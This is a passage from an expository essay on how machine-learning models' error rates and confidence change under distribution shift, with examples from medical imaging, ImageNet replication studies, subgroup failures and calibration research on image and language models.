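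In *Estimating Performance for Safe Deployment of Machine Learning Models*, Li, Kamnitsas and colleagues (2026) tested several confidence-based estimators on 197 shifts, using everyday photographs and images of skin lesions. The threshold method missed the true accuracy by 4.4 percentage points on average. Setting a separate threshold for each possible answer cut this to 3.5 points, and also rescaling the confidence scores cut it to 2.9. Such estimates are good enough to detect a collapse in accuracy, but they are a poor substitute for a measured error rate of 3.8 percent, since an error of 3 points could mean the difference between 1 and 7 percent.

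Sensitivity, which a hospital may care about more, was much harder to estimate. Across the methods, the estimates were off by an average of 20 points, or 15 with the improvement. Large changes in the mix of answers also made accuracy harder to estimate. When the new photographs came only from the two rarest categories in the training data, the accuracy estimates were off by an average of 27 points, or 22 with the improvement.

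Another family of estimators compares the answers of different programs. In *Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022), Baek, Jiang and colleagues studied hundreds of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern image recognition. Earlier researchers had plotted each network's accuracy on old data against its accuracy on new data, and the points often formed a nearly straight line. Drawing that line requires labels for the new data. But Baek and colleagues found that when they plotted how often pairs of networks agreed on the old data against how often they agreed on the new data, the points fell on almost the same line. Agreement needs no labels, so an evaluator can draw the line from agreement and use it to convert a network's accuracy on the old data into an estimate of its accuracy on the new data.

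Where this pattern held, the estimates were within 2 points of the truth on average. It held for satellite photographs and for pictures with artificial fog, but not for wildlife photographs from automatic cameras or images of cancer tissue. In those two cases the agreement points also failed to form a line, so an evaluator would have had reason to distrust the estimate before seeing any labels. The matching lines are an observed regularity that Baek and colleagues found only for neural networks, so there is no reason to expect the method to work on a group of radiologists.

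Agreement can be informative even when the assumption used to justify it is false. Some earlier work justified using agreement by assuming that the programs' confidence matched their accuracy. *ODP-Bench* (2025) reports that this assumption was badly wrong for two sets of shifted images, yet estimates based on agreement still ranked accuracies with rank correlations of 0.93 and 0.98, where 1 is a perfect ranking. This helps someone choose between programs, but every estimate could be 10 points too high without changing the ranking.

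Agreement is weaker evidence when programs make the same mistakes, and language models often do. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared 2,485 pairs of models. When both models were wrong, they gave the same wrong answer about 60 percent of the time. If each had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have matched a third of the time. The overlap was greater for more accurate models, so agreement between the best models may be the weakest evidence.

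According to *When does distribution shift break graph neural networks calibration?* (2026), researchers validated the threshold and agreement methods mainly on covariate shift in collections of separate images or texts. In a network of bank accounts, by contrast, a program may judge each account partly by its neighbors, so a change in one account can affect the answers for several others.

Mishra and Liu say that such estimators do well on average but often overstate performance after a large shift, when reliability matters most. They improve Rosenfeld and Garg's more pessimistic method, in which an evaluator trains a second program, the critic, to agree with the original program on old cases and disagree with it as much as possible on new ones. The original program's error rate on new cases is then unlikely to exceed its old rate plus the increase in disagreement between the two programs.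 Mishra and Liu stop the critic from disagreeing about new cases that closely resemble old ones, which gives a tighter limit. Both versions assume that the correct labels differ from the original program's no more than the critic's do, and that one labeling rule applies everywhere. The second assumption sets λ to zero and so rules out concept shift.

### Buying a few new labels

A hospital can avoid most of these assumptions by labeling some of its own cases. *Prediction-Powered Active Testing* (2026) notes that a random sample gives an unbiased but usually noisy estimate. With 100 labels and a true error rate of 11 percent, the margin of error is about 6 points. With 240 labels it is about 4 points, the same as for the reweighted result from 1,000 old films. The fresh sample would also reveal a new virus or a new reporting rule, which the reweighted result can't do.

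An evaluator can estimate an error rate more precisely from the same number of labels by choosing which cases to label. *Active Testing of Large Language Models via Approximate Neyman Allocation* (2026) applies an old idea from survey design to language models, with a budget of 100 labels. The evaluator takes more cases from the groups where results vary most, then weights each group by its true share of cases. At the referral hospital, the best division of 100 labels would be about 26 easy films and 74 hard ones, which would cut the margin of error from 6.1 to 5.3 points. The gain is modest and depends on having a good idea beforehand of which films are hard.

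New labels can also help predict which answers are wrong. *Audited Conformal Prediction for Classification under Unknown Distribution Shift* (Zhou, Fathony and colleagues, 2026) uses a small labeled sample from the new population to train an "audit" model that estimates how reliable the old program is on each case. When the program looks unreliable, the system gives a longer list of possible answers. The method can guarantee that the list contains the right answer in, say, 90 percent of cases, without assuming anything about how the new population differs from the old. The guarantee holds only on average, and only while later cases resemble the labeled sample.

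Labeling a random sample of cases works just as well for measuring people's errors. If the referral hospital pays for 240 diagnoses, it can compare them with its radiologists' answers as easily as with the program's.

### Five people and three programs on new photographs

We can tell from theory that the error rates of people and machines can both change, but not which changes more. Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues compared the two directly in *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (2020). ImageNet is a large collection of photographs, sorted into 1,000 categories, that researchers have long used to test image recognition. In 2019 a group including several of the same researchers built a second test set, ImageNetV2, by following the original procedure as closely as they could. Even the best programs scored about 11 percentage points lower on it.

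To make a fair comparison, Shankar and colleagues first fixed the scoring. Many photographs show several things, such as a desk with a laptop and a mug, but ImageNet accepts only one answer. Three of the researchers reviewed 40,683 photographs and marked every answer that programs had given as acceptable or not. Five people then trained for about two months and labeled 2,000 photographs, half from each set, in random order. These are the resulting error rates for the five people and three well-known programs:

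| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 15.8% | 24.3% |
| AdvProp | 6.4% | 11.7% |
| FixRes | 4.5% | 10.4% |
| Person A | 8.1% | 8.9% |
| Person B | 5.3% | 6.1% |
| Person C | 3.8% | 3.3% |
| Person D | 4.3% | 5.2% |
| Person E | 2.7% | 3.5% |

On the new photographs, the programs lost between 5.3 and 8.4 points of accuracy, while each person's accuracy changed by less than 1 point. FixRes, the best of the programs, made more than twice as many errors on the new photographs as on the originals. It had done better than persons A and B on the originals but did worse than all five people on the new ones, so a buyer who relied on the original scores would have wrongly expected it to beat A and B.

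All five people tested were also authors of the study, and persons A, B and C had reviewed the labels of the test photographs, then stayed away from the photographs for at least six months. Memory probably doesn't explain the finding, because persons D and E had never seen the photographs and their results changed just as little. With 1,000 photographs from each set, the margin of error on one person's change is about 2 points, so the people may not have been as steady as the table suggests, but the programs' losses are too large to be chance.

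The participants were also unusually well prepared. They had a 400-page guide, could look at 100 examples of each category, and sometimes spent up to 40 minutes on one photograph. The study shows that careful people can have a stable error rate across a small shift, but not that a busy radiologist's rate would stay the same at another hospital.

Researchers also disagree about what the shift was. ImageNetV2's builders tried to match the original set's difficulty by asking crowd workers whether each photograph showed the object named in its label. In *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (2020), Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues pointed out that only a few workers judged each photograph, so some unclear photographs got high scores by luck, and choosing photographs by score made the new set harder than the scores suggested. They estimated that this bias explained all but 3.6 points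 of the 11.7-point drop in accuracy.

Most of the programs' losses may therefore have the same cause as the jump from 3.8 to 11 percent at the referral hospital, a harder mix of cases. That makes the programs look less fragile, but it doesn't make the second premise true. The builders were trying to reproduce the original test, yet their photographs changed the programs' error rates by several points while hardly affecting the people's.

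The programs in the table date from 2020 or earlier, and newer ones can cope better. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that OpenAI's CLIP, which learned from captioned pictures on the web, matched an older network's accuracy on ImageNet. On ImageNetV2, CLIP lost 6.1 points and the older network lost 11.9, both under the original one-answer scoring. Error rates still change with the cases in 2026, though. The X-ray software's sensitivity differed between four hospitals, and the AI agents did worse on hurriedly worded tasks.

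### Decay over time

The kinds of cases a program handles can change over time, even if it stays in the same place. Vela, Sharp and colleagues (2022), in *Temporal quality degradation in AI models*, trained four standard kinds of model on 32 datasets from fields such as healthcare and finance, then tested them on data from later dates. Performance declined with time in 91 percent of the 128 combinations of model and dataset. Some models got worse gradually, while others stayed accurate for a long time and then failed abruptly, so a good result one year did not always predict a good result the next. The 91 percent figure doesn't show how much performance declined. The researchers also didn't retrain the models, which a careful owner would do.

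Decay is likely to be faster where people have a reason to cause it. Zhou and colleagues give the example of fraud detection, where criminals keep changing their methods to get past the program.

Human error rates also go out of date. American radiologists' sensitivity in breast screening improved between 1996 and 2004, so by 2004 the 1996 figure was too pessimistic. People can learn on the job, while a program that nobody updates can't adapt when the cases change.

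Whether the judge is a person or a machine, the remedy is to measure the error rate again. The number of new labels needed depends on how small a change matters. If the error rate had risen from 3.8 to 11 percent, 240 new labels would almost certainly be enough to detect it. An 80 percent chance of detecting a rise from 3.8 to 5 percent would require about 2,200.

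## Failures that an average conceals

New labels can bring a program's error rate at a hospital up to date, but the rate is still an average over all patients. Suppose the program is wrong on half the cases in a subgroup that makes up 1 percent of patients, and on 4 percent of everyone else. Its overall error rate is 0.01 × 50 + 0.99 × 4, or about 4.5 percent. If it did as well on the subgroup as on the rest, the rate would be 4 percent. A test on 1,000 patients has a margin of error of about 1.3 points, so an evaluator couldn't tell from the total whether the program was failing the subgroup.

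In hidden stratification, a program does badly on a subgroup that the test data do not identify, so the average conceals the failure. Even if someone identifies the subgroup, a test of 1,000 patients includes only about ten of its members if they make up 1 percent of patients. If the program is wrong on five of the ten, the 95 percent confidence interval for its error rate in the subgroup runs from 19 to 81 percent. Narrowing the margin to 10 percentage points either way would take about 96 members of the subgroup, and an evaluator sampling at random would have to test about 9,600 patients to find them.

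At a hospital where the subgroup makes up 20 percent of patients, the program's overall error rate is 13.2 percent, almost three times the original rate. Reweighting the old results would predict this increase, but only if someone had recorded which patients belonged to the subgroup. Each new patient may look ordinary, so the case-by-case detectors that Koch and colleagues tested would probably miss the change.

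### Searching for subgroups by hand

*Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) describes three ways to look for such subgroups. In schema completion, someone lists the subgroups in advance and experts label every test case by subgroup. This can find only the subgroups on the list. In error auditing, an expert looks for a pattern in the program's mistakes. In the example above, about five of the program's 45 errors would come from 1 percent of the patients, and an expert might notice if those five had something visible in common. In algorithmic measurement, software groups similar cases and an evaluator checks whether any group has a high error rate.

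The researchers first tried schema completion on CIFAR-100, a set of 60,000 small photographs in 20 broad categories, each made up of five narrower ones. A program trained only on the broad categories was sometimes more than 30 points less accurate on the worst narrow category than on the broad category containing it. When the researchers removed three-quarters of the dolphin photographs from the training data, accuracy fell from 69 to 65 percent on marine mammals as a whole and from 78 to 64 percent on dolphins. Mislabeling a quarter of the mountain photographs lowered accuracy by 17 points on mountains but only 5 on their broad category.

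Those experiments demonstrate two causes of hidden stratification, low prevalence and poor labels. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues name two more, subtle features and spurious cues, and looked for all four in X-rays. One program caught 98 percent of 643 hip fractures but only 90 percent of the 38 subtle ones. (With so few cases, the interval for the subtle fractures runs from roughly 76 to 96 percent.)

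A second program separated normal from abnormal X-rays of bones and joints. The researchers scored it by AUC, the chance that it ranks a random abnormal film above a random normal one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. It scored 0.91 overall, 0.98 on films with metal implants and 0.76 on films with degenerative joint disease. Joint disease was the most common abnormality they labeled and implants the least common, so prevalence can't explain the gap. Metal is obvious on an X-ray, whereas joint disease is subtle, and the original labels had marked only 60 percent of the joint-disease films as abnormal.

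The most worrying case came from an error audit. A radiologist reviewed the mistakes of a program trained on a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays and noticed that many of the pneumothoraces it missed had no chest drain, the tube doctors insert to let the air out. The radiologist then checked every pneumothorax in the test set for a drain, and 80 percent had one. The program's AUC was 0.87 overall, but 0.94 with a drain and 0.77 without. At a setting that cleared half of the X-rays without pneumothorax, it missed 1 percent of the cases with a drain and 15 percent of those without.

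The drain is a spurious cue because it treats the condition and is not a sign of it. Patients who have one are in little danger, while an untreated pneumothorax can kill, so the program did worst on the patients who most needed a diagnosis. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues report relative differences of over 20 percent on clinically important subgroups, and the program's 0.94 on patients with drains is 22 percent higher than its 0.77 on those without. The cue may not explain the whole gap, because radiologists also commonly miss small untreated pneumothoraces, which are subtle.

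Simple clustering software would have hinted at this problem. Drains appeared in 17 percent of the films in the high-error cluster and 84 percent of those in the low-error one. But the same software failed to separate the implants or the joint disease in the bone X-rays, so finding no suspicious cluster is weak evidence that a program has no hidden weakness.

### A program trained on finer labels

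Developers can sometimes prevent such failures. In *Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?*, Seah, Tang and colleagues (2021) tested Annalise CXR, a commercial program trained to recognize 124 findings on chest X-rays, including drains. Three specialist chest radiologists labeled 2,557 examinations. The researchers then measured the program's AUC for pneumothorax in four subgroups: patients with no drain, those with no fractures, those with no air under the skin, and those who were not upright for the X-ray.

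A fall of more than 0.05 in AUC counted as clinically significant. The program was non-inferior in every subgroup, meaning that the confidence interval excluded a fall that large. This was true for both simple pneumothorax and tension pneumothorax, a more dangerous form that pushes the structures in the middle of the chest to one side. For simple pneumothorax, the AUC was 0.981 overall and 0.986 without a drain. It dropped most, to 0.968, in patients who were not upright, the only one of the four subgroups that the developers had not labeled for training. That fits the idea that finer labels help, although a pneumothorax is also harder to see when the patient is lying down.

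The company that sells the program paid for the study, and nine of the 11 authors, though not Oakden-Rayner, were its employees or on secondment to it. The study included only 65 simple pneumothoraces without a drain and 49 tension pneumothoraces in total, and its test films came from the same population as the training films. AUC measures only how well a program ranks cases, so a program could have the same AUC in two subgroups and still miss more cases in one of them at the threshold a hospital uses.

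Even so, the study is good evidence that the drain problem can be fixed. It is weaker evidence about hidden stratification in general, because somebody had already thought of all four subgroups.

### Letting software find the subgroups

Automatic subgroup discovery is meant to find groups that nobody has named. Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues tested it as a way to monitor performance in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, a paper for the 2025 MICCAI conference on medical imaging. Their method uses CLIP, a network trained on captioned web pictures, to turn each image into a list of numbers, with similar images getting similar lists. It combines this list with the tested program's output for the image, then sorts the images into 15 clusters. The sorting needs no labels, so a hospital could apply it to new images, but counting the errors in each cluster still requires labels.

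To check the method against a known answer, the researchers added two marks to chest X-rays, a hospital tag and some bright vertical lines, and made both more common on X-rays with disease. A program trained on these X-rays came to rely on the marks. An evaluator who knew about only one mark would have badly underestimated the gap between the best and worst groups. The method's clusters captured the true gap without any information about either mark.

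They then used unaltered X-rays to test a program that looks for an enlarged heart. Its accuracy differed fairly little between patients grouped by recorded facts such as age and sex. But subgroup discovery consistently found clusters with less than 60 percent accuracy, compared with around 90 percent for most clusters, and the clusters did not correspond well to sex, age or ethnicity. On photographs of skin lesions, it found a cluster of 738 lesions, 17 of them malignant, on which a second program was only 5 percent accurate.

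The skin result is less alarming than it sounds. The program was wrong on 95 percent of a cluster that contained only 17 cancers, so it must have called at least 680 harmless lesions malignant. The method groups lesions partly by the program's output, so it tends to put flagged lesions together. When a disease is rare, most flagged cases are harmless even if the program is good.

The same caution applies to the follow-up, *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI* (Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues, 2026). On 22,281 test X-rays, the program's sensitivity for an enlarged heart ranged from 10 to 98 percent across the discovered clusters, compared with 39 to 60 percent across groups based on recorded facts. In the cluster at 98 percent, the program called nearly every X-ray positive, so it caught almost every enlarged heart but correctly cleared only 2 percent of the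 normal ones. The wide range partly reflects how the method sorts X-rays.

Other clusters are harder to dismiss. One of the least accurate had many patients with pacemakers, which suggests another spurious cue. When the researchers retrained the program to do better on that cluster, its accuracy on pacemaker films, averaged over positive and negative cases, rose from 70.0 to 73.2 percent, though only 200 test films had pacemaker labels. Two other clusters had similar recorded characteristics but differed by 24 points in sensitivity, and the researchers couldn't find out why. They propose sending patients in weak clusters to a specialist even when the weakness is unexplained. This is a sensible use of the method, since a hospital can avoid relying on the program for those patients without knowing why it fails.

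Clustering can't find every failure. *Revealing Hidden Failure Modes in Chest X-ray Classification via Spectral Domain Analysis* (2026) points out that a program's internal features often suppress the irregularities that cause its failures, so clustering those features won't reveal the failures. Testing many groups also produces false alarms. If an evaluator tests 20 independent groups with no real differences, using the usual 5 percent standard, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64 percent. Bissoto and colleagues corrected for this, but such corrections make failures in small groups harder to detect. *meval* (2025), which presents software for subgroup analysis, adds that much existing statistical work on comparing programs assumes that both have read the same films, whereas two subgroups contain different patients.

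Wrong labels can also keep a comparison between groups from revealing a failure. Suppose doctors have often missed a disease in one group of patients, so some of those patients are labeled healthy in the training data. Jones, Roschewitz and Glocker (2023), in *The Role of Subgroup Separability in Group-Fair Medical Image Classification*, show mathematically that the result depends on whether the program can recognize the group from the image. If it can, it learns a separate, worse rule for that group, and comparing groups reveals the problem. Otherwise, it learns one blended rule, and its performance drops equally in every group.

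The researchers tested this by mislabeling a quarter of the sick patients in one group as healthy. The programs' accuracy on that group fell most when they could easily identify who belonged to it, as with sex in chest X-rays. When they couldn't, the researchers detected no significant loss, because the correct labels on other patients mostly offset the wrong ones. The researchers had clean labels for the final test, but a hospital whose test labels contain the same mistakes would count some of the program's misses as correct answers.

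### Subgroup failures in current products

*Real-world performance of a Food and Drug Administration–approved artificial intelligence tool* (Ambinder, Paulbeck and colleagues, 2026) examines 24,427 screening mammograms from a hospital system that uses Transpara, a program that rates each examination as low, intermediate or elevated risk. About a fifth of the women had had breast surgery or had a biopsy clip, a small marker that doctors leave in the breast after taking a sample.

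The program gave an elevated rating to about 3.4 percent of women without cancer overall, but the rate was 2.7 percent among those with neither surgery nor a clip, 5.9 percent among those who had had surgery and 6.2 percent among those with only a clip. Of the women with an elevated rating, 13.6 percent in the first group had cancer, compared with about 5 percent in each of the other two. The manufacturer had expected 16.7 percent.

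These false alarm rates are precise because each group included thousands of women without cancer. The program's miss rates are much less certain. It rated 19 of 21 cancers in the surgery group and 18 of 20 in the clip group as at least intermediate risk, and Ambinder and colleagues conclude that its sensitivity was "preserved". Its sensitivity in the other women was 92 percent, but the confidence intervals for these two groups run from about 70 to 97 percent, so a true sensitivity of 75 percent would also fit the data.

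Programs that look for bleeding in the brain also do worse on some kinds of bleed than their average suggests. *Diagnostic performance and clinical applications of artificial intelligence for intracranial bleeding detection*, a meta-analysis, found that commercial programs were about 8 points less sensitive in clinical use than in validation studies. For epidural bleeds, which lie between the skull and the brain's outer lining, the drop in sensitivity was about 13 points.

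Checking the usual demographic groups can miss such weaknesses. *Subgroup evaluation to understand performance gaps in deep learning-based classification* found that mammography models were more likely to miss abnormalities with architectural distortion, in which the breast tissue looks pulled out of shape. Race and breast density had no significant association with misses, so an audit by race would not have revealed this weakness. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) also warns that clinically relevant failures don't always match the information developers have recorded. Developers often don't report even the standard groups. Bissoto and colleagues cite a review that found race or ethnicity reported for fewer than 4 percent of FDA-approved AI devices, and age groups for fewer than 19 percent.

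Language models allow a more direct test, because an evaluator can change a patient's group by editing a word. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) describes an experiment by Wang, Wang and Yang with 20 teams of language models, which combined five open-weight models with four discussion formats. The teams assessed real emergency cases in versions that differed only in the patient's stated race. In 57 of 60 runs, they treated Black patients as more urgent than otherwise identical patients with no stated race, and in the other three there was no difference. According to SmarterArticles, a team can do this even if its members pass checks on accuracy and group averages. The experiment doesn't establish how urgent the cases were. It was also possible only because the researchers had thought of race, and a similar test on X-rays would be much harder, because the evaluator would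 have to edit something like a drain out of the image.

### Whether human subgroup errors are better known

An individual expert's subgroup errors are usually less well known than a program's. Lobular breast cancer, for example, tends to grow in thin strands and can be hard to see. *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* covers 95 cancers, 15 of them lobular. Six of the 15 lobular cancers and 9 of the other 80 were missed by at least one human first reader. The AI missed 2 of the 15 and 6 of the 80. These figures suggest that people also do worse on some subgroups, but they don't show that the AI was better, because several people seem to have read each case, which gave the humans more chances to miss it.

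If 3 in every 1,000 women screened have cancer and 16 percent of the cancers are lobular, about one woman in 2,100 has a lobular cancer. A radiologist who reads 5,000 mammograms a year would see two or three of them annually, and would need about 40 years to see the 96 required for a 10-point margin of error. A national service can pool the readings of all its radiologists. At the same rates, the nearly three million Norwegian screen readings would include about 1,400 readings of lobular cancers, enough to measure how often radiologists as a group miss them.

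When researchers score people and programs on the same patients, the subgroup figures are about equally uncertain. *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (Warren, Venton and colleagues, 2026) used past records from 45,602 women in the English screening program to compare two human readers with one human reader plus a Google AI program. People settled disagreements in both arrangements. The records included 723 cancers, but 25 of the 29 subgroups had fewer than 300 cancers each. Among the 35 cancers imaged on Siemens machines, the arrangement with the AI caught 5.7 percentage points fewer, with an interval from 14.3 points fewer to no difference. The study also left out women with breast implants because the AI program excludes them, so a screening service could work out only its radiologists' error rate for those women.

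The mammography records that Ambinder and colleagues used also contain human errors. The radiologists, who could see the program's ratings, missed 8 of 41 cancers in women with previous surgery or a clip, and 10 of 164 in other women. Radiologists may really be worse at detecting cancer in the first group, but some of the difference could be due to how the cancers were found. Nine of the 18 missed cancers were found on MRI scans of women under surveillance for high risk. If women with previous surgery or biopsies are more likely to have those scans, more of their missed cancers will be on record.

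The program's errors become easier to measure than a radiologist's only once someone names the subgroup. Several hospitals could collect 400 lobular cancers from their archives, run the program on all of them in a day and learn its sensitivity to within about 4 percentage points. A radiologist could read the same films over several days, but would probably miss fewer cancers than in ordinary screening because of the prevalence effect. Stored decisions make both kinds of error easier to measure. Ambinder and colleagues sorted their patients by searching the written reports for keywords, and could then count the program's and the radiologists' errors without anyone rereading a film.

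This advantage depends on knowing what to look for and having labeled cases. The program that relied on chest drains had a published score for pneumothorax, and rerunning it on the same films would only have reproduced that score. The failure could be measured only after a radiologist noticed the drains and labeled them. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues suggest that human experts are better protected against such failures because they work hard to learn to recognize rare, dangerous and subtle forms of disease. That is plausible, but the prevalence effect counts against it, and the study tested no human readers on the subgroups where its programs failed.

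## Whether stated confidence survives a change of conditions

An unknown average error rate would matter less if a program's confidence showed which of its answers were likely to be wrong. A hospital could accept the confident answers and have a radiologist check the rest, whatever its mix of patients. This works only if the program is calibrated on that hospital's patients, and calibration measured elsewhere may not hold for them. Accuracy estimates that use a program's confidence instead of labels have the same weakness.

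### Expected calibration error

Evaluators usually summarize miscalibration as expected calibration error, or ECE. They sort a program's answers into groups by stated confidence, such as 80 to 90 percent, and find the gap in each group between average confidence and the share of correct answers. ECE is the average gap, weighted by the size of the groups:

ECE = Σ (*n*ᵢ/*N*) × |accuracyᵢ − confidenceᵢ|

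Here *n*ᵢ is the number of answers in group *i*, and *N* is the total number of answers.

Suppose a program gives 100 answers in testing, each at 90 percent confidence, and 90 are right. Its expected calibration error (ECE) is zero. In use, it gives another 100 answers at the same confidence, but only 70 are right, so the ECE rises to 0.2. If a hospital sends only answers below 90 percent confidence to a radiologist, it accepts all 100 of these, expecting 10 errors but getting 30.

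A change in the mix of cases alone can make the program overconfident. Suppose 90 of the 100 test films were easy ones, which the program reads correctly 95 percent of the time, and 10 were hard ones, which it reads correctly 45 percent of the time. Its overall accuracy is then 90 percent, which matches its stated confidence. At a hospital where half of the films are hard, it still states 90 percent confidence but is right only 70 percent of the time. It was calibrated on average but not for either kind of film. If it had stated 95 percent confidence on easy films and 45 percent on hard ones, it would have stayed calibrated at both hospitals.

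Confidence can also have a low ECE without helping anyone decide which answers to check. A program that is right on 80 percent of films and gives 80 percent confidence on every one has an ECE of zero, but a radiologist with time to check only a fifth of the films couldn't use that confidence to choose among them. For that job, confidence only has to rank wrong answers below right ones. Evaluators can score the ranking by AUC, which here is the chance that a random correct answer has higher confidence than a random wrong one.

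### Temperature scaling and ensembles

Overconfidence became common as neural networks improved. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (2017) found that the average confidence of LeNet, an early image network, closely matched its accuracy, while a newer network's confidence was well above its accuracy. Engineers often correct this with temperature scaling, which divides the network's score for each possible answer by the same number, *T*, before software converts the scores to probabilities. If there are only two possible answers and their scores differ by 4, the unscaled confidence in the higher one is 1/(1 + e⁻⁴), or 98 percent. With *T* = 2, the difference shrinks to 2 and the confidence falls to 88 percent. Scaling doesn't change which answer has the highest score, so accuracy stays the same.

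Engineers choose *T* to fit labeled cases from the original setting, so it can't account for a later change. In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, which became the standard benchmark, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) tested how much this matters. They distorted photographs in 16 ways, such as blurring, at five strengths each, and substituted random values for some of the data given to a program that predicts clicks on advertisements. They compared temperature scaling with several other methods, including dropout and ensembles. Dropout switches off random parts of a network and averages many runs. An ensemble averages the probabilities from several networks (here ten), each trained separately from a different random starting point.

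The table gives the ECE that each method reached or exceeded on the worst quarter of the altered data:

| | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) | ImageNet photographs | Ad clicks |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 0.288 | 0.164 | 0.135 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.180 | 0.129 | 0.149 |
| Dropout | 0.174 | 0.109 | 0.116 |
| Ensemble | 0.110 | 0.053 | 0.141 |

Temperature scaling worked well on the original photographs and under small shifts. Under larger shifts it still helped but left a large error, and on the ad data it made calibration worse. Ensembles did best on photographs, probably because separately trained networks tend to make similar predictions on familiar images and different ones on unfamiliar images, so averaging them lowers confidence on the unfamiliar images, where it should be lower. Most of the benefit came from the first five networks, though five took about five times as much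 computation to train and run as one. On the ad data, ensembles had no advantage in ECE, although they usually did best on other measures.

Every method became less well calibrated as the shift grew, and good calibration on the original data was usually a poor predictor of calibration on the shifted data. Results were worst when none of the available answers was right. Ovadia and colleagues trained programs to recognize 10 classes of bacteria from their DNA, then tested them on data that included 60 unfamiliar classes. Even with the best method, more than 35 percent of the answers given with at least 90 percent confidence were wrong, when at most 10 percent should have been.

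### Calibration under real changes of setting

Artificially blurring images may be a poor way to simulate moving a model to a new hospital. In *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025) used real changes instead. They trained 420 models on eight tasks and tested them on images including chest X-rays from another collection, mammograms from other scanners, tissue samples with different staining, eye images from other countries, and wildlife photographs from new places.

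For a single network, the most reliable correction was to fit *T* to the usual labeled cases plus a small number of texture pictures unrelated to the task. For the textures, the researchers set every answer as equally likely. About one texture picture for every ten ordinary cases worked well. This improved calibration under shift on all eight tasks, including the medical ones. More elaborate methods designed for shifted data were often no better.

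On five of the eight tasks, including chest X-rays, better calibration on shifted data came with worse calibration on the original data. This is probably because the texture pictures raise *T*, which lowers confidence everywhere. Suppose a program is right 90 percent of the time at its original hospital and 70 percent at a new one. If its confidence is 90 percent, its ECE is zero at the original hospital and 0.2 at the new one. Lowering its confidence to 80 percent makes the ECE 0.1 at both. That is a sensible precaution if the new cases are harder, but it doesn't show how hard they are. If they are easier, the lower confidence makes calibration worse.

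Ensembles also did well here. The best overall results came from adapting three foundation models (networks already trained on huge general collections) to the task, applying temperature scaling to each, and then averaging their outputs. Scaling after averaging tended to give better calibration on the original data but worse calibration on the new data. Adding texture pictures, which was part of the best recipe for a single network, often made ensembles worse.

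Foundation models don't solve the problem by themselves. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested some trained on satellite images. Under fairly heavy artificial cloud, one had an expected calibration error of 0.400 before temperature scaling and 0.403 after. Ensembles reduced the error, but it remained large.

### When human labelers disagree

All these measurements assume that each case has one right answer. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (Dogah, 2026) examines cases where people disagree about the answer. One dataset has about 51 human labels for each small photograph. Another has 100 judgments for each pair of sentences on whether one follows from the other, contradicts it or does neither. If 60 people choose one answer and 40 choose another, a majority label records the first as correct, and a program with 99 percent confidence in it looks excellent.

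Dogah fitted *T* to majority labels and compared the resulting probabilities with the full spread of human answers. In all nine combinations of model and dataset, the probabilities matched that spread less well than when *T* was fitted to it directly. The best *T* for matching people was 1.3 to 3.5 times higher, so the usual procedure of fitting to majority labels left the models too confident. The Brier score was worse by an average of 0.003 for photographs and 0.079 for sentences.

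Some of the gap for sentences may come from a change of data, because Dogah fitted the better *T* to half of the ambiguous test examples and the ordinary one to a separate set. The models were also small by current standards. Still, a radiology department that replaces single readers with a panel could find that a program's confidence no longer matches the labels, even if the films are the same.

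### Risk scores that drift

Hospitals often use a model's probability directly, for example to decide which patients need closer monitoring. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury* (2017), Davis, Lasko and colleagues built seven models to predict which patients in American veterans' hospitals would develop sudden kidney damage, then tested them on the following nine years of admissions. The models ranked patients about as well as before, but all came to overestimate the risk. The overestimates grew over time in the regression models but stayed small in a neural network and a random forest (a large set of decision trees).

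The overestimates were closely linked to changes in how often patients developed kidney damage. Prevalence shift produces this kind of error. Suppose the share of patients with a disease falls from 10 to 5 percent and nothing else changes. The odds of disease fall from 1/9 to 1/19, so every patient's odds should be multiplied by 9/19. A patient with a stated risk of 20 percent (odds of 1/4) now has a risk of about 10.6 percent. The ranking of patients doesn't change, because the correction lowers everyone's odds by the same factor.

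A hospital that knows the new prevalence can make this correction without relabeling old cases, but it has to be sure that only the prevalence changed. In the kidney study, the relation between patients' characteristics and the outcome also changed.

### Language models

A language model's confidence can mean the probability it gives to the words of its answer, the percentage it states when asked how sure it is, or how often it gives the same answer when asked the same question repeatedly. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues, 2025) uses the third measure, counting "Paris" and "It's Paris" as the same answer. They found that base models, which are trained only to predict text, are well calibrated on factual questions.

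They attribute this to how models are trained. If a model gives 70 percent of its probability to answers that are right only 60 percent of the time, shifting some probability elsewhere would improve its predictions, so training should remove the excess. Developers then put base models through post-training, which teaches them to follow instructions and give answers that people rate highly. Post-training with reinforcement learning consistently damaged calibration, as did having a model write out its reasoning before answering. On their account, a model can be calibrated in this sense only if it can predict, before it starts writing, which answer it will give, and long reasoning makes that difficult.

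The way developers score models may add to the problem. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) points out that most benchmarks give zero for both a wrong answer and "I don't know". A guess with a 20 percent chance of being right earns 0.2 points on average, so training for a high score rewards guessing. The same paper cites evidence that instruction-tuned models are more confident in an answer when it appears as their own than when the user supplies it, which is a reason to be wary of asking a model to check its own work.

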